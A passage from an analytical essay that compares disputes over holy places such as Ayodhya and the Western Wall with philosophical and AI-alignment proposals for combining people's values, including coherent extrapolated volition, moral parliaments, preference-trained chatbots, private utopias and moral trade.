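The clearest offer of money for a holy place in these cases came in 1918, shortly after Britain took Jerusalem. The Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann offered at least £75,000 to buy the ground in front of the Western Wall from a Muslim endowment and rehouse its residents. The British governor liked the idea and hoped some of the money would go to Muslim schools, but Muslim opposition ended the negotiations. Israel took the ground by force in 1967 and demolished the houses.

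At Ayodhya, the court supplied the land and left Muslims to pay for the building. The trust in charge planned a mosque with a hospital, library, museum and community kitchen, but donations fell far short, according to *Why Ayodhya's Mosque Project Is Changing Course* (Maurya, 2026). By July 2026 the trust had raised only 15 million rupees, according to the newspaper *Kannada Prabha* (Badiger, 2026). In December the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* (2026) reported that the trust was preparing to build a three-storey mosque for 50 million rupees, without the kitchen or the library.

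The fundraisers for the temple collected more than 20 billion rupees in early 2021. India has about six Hindus for every Muslim, but that explains only a small part of the difference between donations for the temple and for the new mosque. Many Muslims apparently did not regard the new mosque as a replacement for the old one. Donations may also have been lower because Indian Muslims are poorer on average than Hindus, and because the plot is about 25 kilometres from the old site, in a village where few of the donors would ever pray. Under extreme material abundance, the mosque trust could have its hospital and library immediately, but the Personal Law Board would still object to exchanging a mosque.

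Money helped in a limited way at the Holy Sepulchre. In 1947 the British braced the shrine around the tomb with steel girders because it was in danger of collapse, and the girders stayed for about seventy years. The restoration that removed them cost only a few million dollars, and donors were willing to pay. But the churches had not consented to the work, because whoever repairs something can claim to own it. They agreed in 2016, a year after the police briefly closed the tomb as unsafe. Donors could then fund the restoration because nobody had to give up a claim in return.

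Even a useful addition to a holy place can reopen a dispute if it changes who is in charge. In 2021 Israel began building a lift at the Cave of the Patriarchs for visitors who could not climb the stairs. Disabled Muslims need a lift as much as disabled Jews do, but Palestinian officials opposed it because Israel had taken land and overridden the Palestinian city government's planning powers to build it.

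Payment did not persuade a community to give up its claim in any of the four places. The Waqf Board's acceptance of the five acres comes closest to an exception, but the court had already awarded the site to the other side, and refusing the plot would not have changed that. The terms the Board chose for itself were mostly promises about other mosques. This fits the experiments with settlers and refugees, in which absolutists responded better to recognition than to money.

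Outside force mattered much more. Each settlement depends on a court, an army or the police, as Powell's argument about enforcement would suggest. Abundance could make guards and cameras almost free, but it would not settle who commands them. That is part of the dispute in both Hebron and Jerusalem, where one of the rival communities controls the police. The most durable settlement is also the one whose enforcers had no claim of their own, which may have helped it last, though four cases are too few to be sure.

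### Shrines that people share quietly

These four places are famous because people have fought over them. A shrine that two religions have shared peacefully for two hundred years gets little attention from journalists and none from peace negotiators, so a list of well-known cases makes sharing look rarer than it is. No one has a full count of shared shrines, so the proportion where sharing ends in violence is unknown.

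Every year on 23 April, Saint George's Day, tens of thousands of people climb a hill on Büyükada, an island near Istanbul, to visit a Greek Orthodox monastery. Most are Muslims. They light candles and wish for things such as a marriage or a baby. The monastery belongs to the Orthodox Church, and the visitors don't dispute this. They want the saint's help, and one visitor can receive it without leaving less for others.

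In Makedonski Brod, a town in North Macedonia, Christians and Muslims visit the same small church with a tomb inside, but they even disagree about who is being honoured there. Christians associate it with Saint Nicholas, and Muslims with a dervish called Hıdır Baba. The anthropologist Glenn Bowman studied the town. In *Shared Shrines and the Discourse of Clashing Civilisations*, he looks at places where people share and places where they refuse to, to find out what disrupts sharing, and pays particular attention to the rise of ethnic, religious and nationalist politics. This agrees with Goddard. A place that neighbours have long shared can become indivisible after someone persuades them that it must belong to only one group.

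Another anthropologist, Robert Hayden, is more sceptical about the peaceful cases. He describes many of them as "antagonistic tolerance", in which the politically dominant community controls the main shrines and lets others in, and the peace lasts while nobody can challenge that dominance. If he is right, the monastery on Büyükada may be peaceful because the Greeks who own it are a tiny minority in Turkey and threaten no one. His explanation works less well for the visitors, who could stay at home but keep climbing the hill to another religion's saint.

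## How proposals for combining everyone's values cope

At all four disputed shrines, a government or a court imposed rules that at least one community would not have chosen. Some philosophers and AI researchers hope for a procedure that could set rules on everyone's behalf and that everyone could accept. Their proposals would merge all values into one decision, give people separate places to live by their own values, or let them trade concessions.

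### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered what a machine far more intelligent than its makers should do for humanity. He thought its programmers had no right to build in their own moral opinions. He proposed that the machine instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". It should act only where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for box B if he knew more.

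Yudkowsky did not expect all such wishes to agree. He proposed weighing them by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves will probably love cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive could understand, the machine should not fill today's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

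These two rules favour opposite sides in the case of the Sunday weavers. Each of the ten weavers cares much more than any of the ninety neighbours, so weighing preferences by strength helps the weavers. But the neighbours want to prevent something, which takes less agreement. Most nosy preferences are wishes that other people would stop doing something, so a procedure that makes prevention easy gives those preferences an advantage.

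Yudkowsky remarks in the Alignment Forum's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that if people's wishes still conflict, the machine should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would want the machine to keep them alive, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave the toppings alone. This works for pizza because all the diners can order their own. But if the machine leaves a disputed shrine alone, whoever has it now keeps it, and the community that lost it is unlikely to consider that neutral.

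Yudkowsky admitted that a majority might do something terrible. If 80% of people remained selfish after this reflection, they might let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, or deprive the other 20% of their say. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He also refused to start by giving each person a separate wish, because people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the machine.

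Arbital adds a fallback in which the people who helped build the machine could reject the result for humanity as a whole. The machine would then repeat the calculation without the parts of people's characters that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. That would remove the wish to dominate, much as Harsanyi removed malice, but it would leave in the wish of a gardener who only wants first prize.

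### Whether reflection would end the conflicts

Yudkowsky's proposal would achieve most if reflection removed nosy preferences and sacred commitments. In an example on Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are kind. If they could see all the emotions behind the campaign, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and might stop campaigning.

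More knowledge could also settle quarrels about facts. Suppose the weavers' neighbours object only because they fear for the weavers' souls. If everyone knew whether God punishes Sunday work, either the neighbours would no longer worry or the weavers would stop working on Sundays. Even brief reflection can soften absolute refusals, as Baron and Leshner found when they asked people to look for exceptions.

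Reflection is less able to resolve conflicts over rank and exclusive claims. Some gardeners who came to understand their own motives perfectly would lose interest in winning first prize, as the people who bought platinum cards for reassurance might lose interest in the cards, but two may still want the prize and so remain in conflict. Two sisters who each want their mother's ring could not both have it, even if they knew everything about it.

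Many people would also refuse to be bound by what they would think after long reflection. Forethought expects some to accept only reflection that cannot lead them away from their starting beliefs, such as a particular religion. Politicians already do this when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they could no longer justify favouring one person over everyone else, but they would probably still buy the present.

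Even people who reflect willingly may reach different conclusions. Forethought compares them to two walkers who start from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whatever directions they took, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People today have done so little moral reflection that their agreement is like the walkers' closeness after ten metres.

Two people who both conclude that only happiness matters would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If there is no objective moral truth, there is little reason to expect them to reach the same answers. If there is one, Forethought suspects that most people would find it too strange to want to act on.

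The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in *An even deeper atheism* by applying an argument about machines to human beings. Some AI safety researchers think that a powerful machine with almost the right values would produce a worthless future. In ordinary situations, almost-right values lead to much the same choices as the right ones. But a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of options, where the two sets of values may lead to very different choices. The option it ranks highest may then be no better than a random one, judged by the right values. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't restricted to machines, since people's values also differ from one another.

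Carlsmith compares moral views to train lines in the San Francisco area, an image he borrows from the writer Scott Alexander. The lines share a route for part of the way, so it doesn't matter which you take, but then they split and end up in opposite corners of the region. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but the universes they would design would have little in common. Carlsmith notes that this happens even between people who think alike in most other ways. Those who want to maximize happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while those who only want to minimize suffering would be content with an empty one.

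Carlsmith grants that people might converge if they reflected, but calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also doubts that reflection would remove people's partiality towards themselves and their families. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they have no shared goal to discover.

How much people would lose under somebody else's values depends on how far apart those values are at the extremes. Suppose Ada and Ben each score a million possible futures, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9, even at the extremes. Ada's favourite future would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average for her and, on average, 4.4 for Ben, so he would lose fairly little. The bleak conclusion that people would lose a lot requires the correlation to weaken as they consider more futures. Carlsmith says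 the argument needs to explain when and why this would happen. One plausible reason is that people with different ends agree on health and wealth only while those are scarce.

Carlsmith thinks many people would make a decent future if they had total power. He also thinks society works partly by keeping anyone from getting that power, so nobody has to find out what they would do with it. If he is right, combining values may matter less than preventing any one person or group from imposing theirs on everything.

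The machine may also have no existing preference to predict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people cannot settle everything by trying to approximate an ideal version of themselves, because they also have to create themselves, often in the present. A man torn between his family's religion and his wife's may have no hidden preference that more thought would reveal, so he has to choose, and each choice would make him a different person.

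### Parliaments of values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. The same model can represent a population, with delegates for each person's values. Delegates can concentrate their influence on the questions they care about most. In Arbital's example, animal-rights activists could protect animals even as a small minority, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them.

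Suppose each of the hundred villagers has 100 points to divide among all the questions the village must settle. If the ninety neighbours each spend 11 points on banning Sunday weaving, the ten weavers need at least 991 of their 1,000 points to outvote them, which leaves them almost no say in anything else. If each neighbour spends 12 points, the total is 1,080 and the weavers lose. A parliament therefore protects a minority's private life much better than a simple majority vote, but the minority has to use its points to keep a freedom that Nozick would say it already had.

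A sacred value does well in this system if nobody else cares much about it, because its delegates can use all their influence on it. If two communities hold the same shrine sacred, their votes cancel out and the delegates must resort to swaps or lotteries. Two delegates who each want first place for their own side have the same problem. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum project to make the model precise, lists exactly how delegates would negotiate among its open questions.

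The starting point of the negotiation can matter more than the votes. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg, who studies such proposals, noticed that this gives enormous power to people who truly want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose such people make up 1% of the population, everyone else agrees on what would be a heaven worth +1, and hell is worth −100. The expected value of failed talks for the other 99% is then

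0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future in which the 99% get nothing is worth 0 to them, which is better than the −0.01 they would get if talks failed. The 1% can therefore demand every resource in the universe in return for leaving the others unharmed. They do not have to bluff, because they would enjoy carrying out the threat. If they could do less harm, they could demand less. For example, if hell were worth −10, failed talks would be worth 0.89 to the others, who would refuse to give up everything.

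### Training AI on pooled judgments

AI companies already combine people's values in a modest way. They show people two answers from a chatbot and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict those choices as scores, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two answers' scores.

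Suppose the village trains a council machine this way by asking everyone whether it should allow Sunday weaving. If the ten weavers want permission and all ninety neighbours prefer a ban, the ban's score is higher by ln 9, or 2.2. If only forty neighbours object and the other fifty choose at random, 65% of the answers favour the ban, which still leads by 0.6, even though the objectors lose only 80 units of wellbeing in total from the weaving and the weavers gain 100. The comparisons record which option people prefer, but not how much they care or whether the matter is any of their business.

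More elaborate versions have the same weakness. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people differ in ways the model cannot see, this method in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. In 2025, Paul Gölz and colleagues showed that the result can fall far short of the highest possible average satisfaction. Someone who would rather die than sell a family grave counts as one vote against selling, the same as someone who slightly dislikes car parks.

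In 2023, Abhilash Mishra applied Sen's theorem to this kind of training. He argued that no single system can always both follow unanimous preferences and respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. He recommended that companies disclose their voting rules and build AI systems for particular groups of users instead of trying to align one system with everyone.

That recommendation resembles giving Prude and Lewd each a copy of the book. Lewd's chatbot would write him erotic stories, and Prude's would not. But Prude also minds what Lewd reads, so he may want the company to stop all its chatbots from writing them. Separate systems remove the need for a common answer about private matters, but they do not satisfy people who want one.

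Other researchers have stopped looking for a common answer. In 2025, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues rejected the assumption that people would agree if they reasoned long enough. They compared society to a patchwork quilt, in which the task is to keep the pieces sewn together, and recommended that AI systems follow the norms of the community where they work. The difficulty then arises where groups with different norms meet. In the weavers' village, a machine that follows local norms must still choose between the weavers' norm and their neighbours'.

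### Voluntary communities

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with the most influential plan for dividing the world. He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that one kind of society could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may found any community they like, as long as others join voluntarily and can leave. A community may be as strict as its members wish, even banning Sunday work or private property.

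Extreme material abundance would make the plan much easier to carry out. Today a dissatisfied villager may be unable to afford a move, and a new community may fail because it has no farmland or doctor. If goods and energy were almost free, a few dozen people could found a comfortable village anywhere there was room.

Nozick also recognized who would remain dissatisfied with his framework. Some utopians are satisfied if their own kind of community exists, and the framework gives them that. Missionaries want everyone to join but will rely on persuasion, so they can accept the framework. Imperialists want everyone to live in one kind of community and are willing to use force, so they will oppose the framework until everyone agrees with them.

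The weavers' neighbours could belong to any of these groups. Suppose half of each neighbour's loss of 2 units comes from the noise of the looms and half from disapproval. If the weavers move to another valley, the noise stops and the total loss falls from 180 to 90. It may fall further, because neighbours who only wanted their own village to keep Sunday holy are now content. But those who believe that nobody anywhere should work on Sunday would still lose 1 unit each from disapproval, even if the weavers moved to another planet.

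Children make it harder to keep communities apart, because people on both sides of the border may regard the children's lives as their business. Nozick thought children should learn about the alternatives open to them, but their parents may not want them to know about a sexually permissive community a hundred miles away. If outsiders insist on telling them, they interfere with how the parents raise their children, but children who don't know about the alternatives can make little use of their right to leave.

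The framework offers more people a chance of high standing, because every new community can honour something different. But it cannot guarantee anyone followers. If a man founds a kingdom and makes himself king, his subjects may leave for a place with a kinder king or no king. If two communities want the same hilltop, the framework cannot give it to both. It protects sacred practices, such as a day of rest, as long as believers don't ask anyone else to observe them.

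### Private utopias

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has suggested that an advanced AI could build every person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Groups who agreed on a utopia could share one. Kosoy offered this as a minimum that a good procedure should reach, and thinks a better future is possible.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that status games and competition between groups make up a huge part of people's lives, and did not see how they could continue in isolation. Kosoy replied that a private utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI, as well as its owner. An ambitious man could therefore have a kingdom without needing anyone from outside.

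This would satisfy someone who enjoys winning and doesn't care whom he beats, but not a woman who wants to be a better violinist than her sister, unless the sister agreed to take part. Dai raised a worse problem, asking whether people would create low-status subjects to lord over or copies of their enemies to punish. Kosoy would forbid copying existing people without their consent but would allow the subjects, and conceded that this could be bad. If the created people have feelings, the plan would satisfy some people's wish for rank by making others suffer.

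Dai then asked why the rule against copying would survive a negotiation in which millions of people wanted to punish one man and only he and a few others objected. Kosoy's answer was a bargain in two stages. In the first, the AI changes each person's utility so that it depends only on that person's own life. If u(a, b) is someone's utility when their own life is a and other people's lives are b, the AI replaces it with

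v(a) = the highest value of u(a, b) for any b.

It treats each person as if everyone else already lived exactly as that person would like. The people, or the AI on their behalf, bargain over these altered utilities. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses everyone's real preferences.

Suppose Prude and Lewd have free copies of the book and the same utilities as before. In the first stage, each man's opinion of the other's reading is ignored, so Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. Their real utilities are then −2 and +1. In the second stage, they look for an outcome they both prefer and find one in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, which gives them −1 and +2. Each gains 1, and no other outcome or lottery gives a higher product of gains.

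Kosoy's method therefore treats nosy preferences much as Chang's compromise does, letting them change another person's life only if that person also gains. Kosoy also expects mutual concessions. If Alice's utopia contains something that disgusts Bob but matters little to her, and Bob's contains something that disgusts Alice, the second bargain removes both.

The method requires a clear boundary between one person's life and another's. A man's wish to spend his days watching an exact copy of his enemy suffer seems to be about his own experiences. Kosoy hopes a better theory could exclude such wishes, but has no complete solution. People would also have reason to misrepresent what they want, for instance by claiming that an outcome they merely dislike would be worse than death.

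Kosoy thinks most people do not care much about what happens far away from them, though they may claim to. That is probably true of many people who tell a survey that divorce is never justifiable, but it seems less true of those who give money to end abortion or factory farming in countries they will never visit.

A private utopia can hold a perfect copy of any shrine. That would satisfy pilgrims who want to pray in such a place, but not a community that believes God chose one particular hill. The community might accept a copy if its members could not tell the difference, but then the AI would be deceiving them about what they consider most important.

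### Nearby and distant resources

*Stratified Utopia* divides the universe by what people care about instead of giving each person a share. It imagines concentric layers, with everyday wants met near Earth and unlimited ones in distant galaxies. The innermost layer is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farms, where people still have jobs and go to parties at weekends. Further out, people live for centuries, then change their bodies, then live inside computers. The outermost layers may have no people, only matter arranged to produce as much as possible of some abstract good.

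The essay gives something like this only about a 5% chance. Both kinds of values must have comparable influence when the division takes place, they must still be satisfied by different things, and the division must last.

Competition for status could upset the plan, as the essay recognizes. If two people each want to own more than the other, both may try to claim distant galaxies. Forethought imagines a similar rivalry over who has the most galaxy-sized art installations. *Stratified Utopia* replies that people show off with expensive things more than with large ones, and that galaxies would be cheap because there are so many. That may keep people from competing over galaxies, but they would instead compete on Earth, where the supply of land is fixed and a house in an old city could become the best way to stand out.

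The essay also argues that rivals would agree to stop competing, since both give something up to compete and their ranks stay the same. The two neighbours with the display cars, who started level, would gain from such an agreement, but someone who is behind and hopes to overtake would not, because it would keep them behind.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing space instead of time, which is sensible for holy places. If everyday values governed the whole universe for a million years and other values governed it afterwards, every sacred site would eventually become raw material for someone else's project. Dividing the universe by distance protects Jerusalem from people who would rather turn it into computers, but not from the competing claims of Jews and Muslims, because both want the same place in the innermost layer.

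The essay proposes firewalls to stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones. These would help people who would merely be upset to learn what happens there. A woman who thinks it wrong to create minds that suffer would not accept ignorance as a solution, any more than the abolitionist would accept a pill for her distress about slavery. The essay says that nobody should have anything to mourn in the best future, but she would have plenty to mourn if she knew what happened in the outer layers.

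### Moral trade

People who care what happens beyond the border could try to trade for a change there. In 2015, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the name *moral trade* to exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. For example, a man who eats meat but worries about poverty might become vegetarian if a vegetarian agrees to give money to the poor. Both think the exchange makes the world better, and neither has to change their mind.

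Under extreme material abundance, half of that trade would disappear, because there would be no poor people to give to. But concessions about conduct would keep their value. Suppose the weavers' neighbours ring the church bells at dawn. If the weavers rest on Sunday, each weaver loses 2 units and each neighbour gains 2. If the neighbours stop the bells, each weaver gains 3 and each neighbour loses 1. If both groups make their concession, everyone gains 1 and no money changes hands. Lewd and Prude could make a similar deal, though someone would have to check that they kept it.

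Forethought explains how a small group can gain a great deal in this way. A millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners prefer the money. Likewise, a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could persuade everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so required little sacrifice. But some coins are in museums and some owners are too attached to theirs to sell, so a collector who wanted one particular coin might get nothing.

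The largest gains come from people who want different things. If a group that needs only 1% of the universe starts with half of it, it can give up 49% and lose almost nothing. A group with linear preferences that started with the other half could then achieve nearly twice as much.

Two groups with linear preferences usually have much less to offer each other. If each spends half the resources on its own purpose, each gets half of what it would get from controlling them all. They could instead spend all the resources on an activity that serves both purposes. If a unit spent this way is worth a fraction h of a unit spent on a group's own ideal, each group gets h instead of ½, so the deal helps both only if h is above ½. It might be 0.9 if one group wants bliss and the other wisdom, but it is close to zero for followers of two gods who each demand exclusive worship. Forethought expects activities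 with a high enough h to be rare at the extreme, because each group's ideal use of resources is likely to be very specific.

Before any trade begins, people with linear preferences can therefore satisfy them roughly as far as their own resources allow. Forethought suggests they might face many rivals, because long reflection may lead more people to adopt such preferences and because people who grow enormously rich run out of other things to want. Growing rich need not make people generous. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about a world where nobody needs money, but it counts against the idea that wealth automatically makes people altruistic.

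Forethought's greatest worry about trade is threats, which could do great damage even if people rarely carried them out. If 1% of all resources went to things that someone considers 100 times as bad as the best use of them is good, that would cancel the value of the other 99% for that person. People with strong scruples would suffer most, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

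According to Forethought, if a legal system prevented such threats, trade would almost completely satisfy most kinds of moral view, though not linear ones. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, used to think that humanity, if it survived, could expect to achieve less than 1% of the possible value. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Trade helps least with the conflicts that were already the hardest. Two communities that value the same hill above everything else have nothing to offer each other in exchange for it. Rivals for first place can agree to compete less wastefully, but someone who wants only to win would accept nothing in return for losing.

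### Decisions that come before the procedure

Each of these proposals must specify whose values count. The Arbital proposal includes everyone alive, even young children and people who have never heard of AI, but leaves out animals and the dead. The reasons are fairness and that living people can protest if left out. The living could still vote to protect animals. One reader commented that this is only one option among many. A rich woman might want people weighted by their present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include future generations.

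The same reader replied to the suggestion that growth will make such quarrels unimportant, saying this may be true for people who only want happy, normal lives. But the reader added that many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences compete for whatever resources exist. Influence over the procedure is also a positional good, since people's shares of it must add up to 100% however rich they become.

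Someone must also decide what the procedure covers. Mishra's private preferences, Kosoy's first-stage bargain and Nozick's communities all require a line between a person's own affairs and other people's. If few things count as a person's own affairs, a majority can ban things that matter only to a minority, and Forethought lists such bans among the ways to lose the best futures. If many things count, people can do what they like to their children and to the minds running on their computers. A vote cannot settle this neutrally, because someone must first decide whether the question should be put to a vote.

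Finally, the parties need to know what happens if they fail to agree. If failure gives every delegate a chance of becoming dictator, people who enjoy cruelty can demand everything. Kosoy would instead assume that everyone dies without an agreement, so that nobody ends up with a life worse than death. That is a low minimum, and under Nash's rule a man whom millions hate might get little more. The assumption also gives a veto to anyone who would rather see humanity end than tolerate a particular sin. Kosoy would exclude such people, so the procedure would succeed partly by leaving out some of the most extreme sacred values.

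Starting from present holdings avoids both problems, but it lets whoever has the shrine keep it until they choose to sell. The people who lost it would need a reason to accept that, and they might reasonably ask to start from the holdings that existed before their loss. Even a procedure that everyone accepts in advance can lose support once people see the result. Arbital concedes that agreement is easier before the machine has produced an answer. Two religions, for example, may both welcome a machine that works out what wiser people would want, because each expects to be proved right.

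| Proposal | Rank | Nosy preferences | Exclusive claims | Sacred values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Helps only people who would lose the wish on reflection | Removes those based on error or hidden hatred; a firm majority may still win | Acts only if the claimants come to agree; otherwise the holder keeps the thing | Gives firm commitments extra weight; opposed ones cancel out |
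| Moral parliament | Cannot put two rivals first | Counts them, so minorities must spend influence to be left alone | Allows swaps and lotteries | Protects those that have no determined opponents |
| Training on pooled judgments | Cannot put two rivals first | Lets many mild objections defeat a few strong interests | Favours the more popular claim | Treats them like mild preferences |
| Voluntary communities | Offers many ladders but no guaranteed followers | Satisfies people who care only about their own community | Cannot place one site in two communities | Protects practices that believers ask only of themselves |
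| Private utopias | Supplies artificial rivals; real ones must consent | Gives effect to them only if everyone affected gains | Supplies copies | Protects private observance |
| Nearby and distant resources | Moves competition to scarce land near Earth | Fails people who care what happens in distant galaxies | Protects holy places from distant projects but not from rival believers | Protects those that concern life on Earth, unless they conflict there |
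| Moral trade | Reduces waste, but somebody still loses | Works if each side can change something the other minds | Works if the claimants value different things most | Allows one concession in return for another; fails if both sides refuse |
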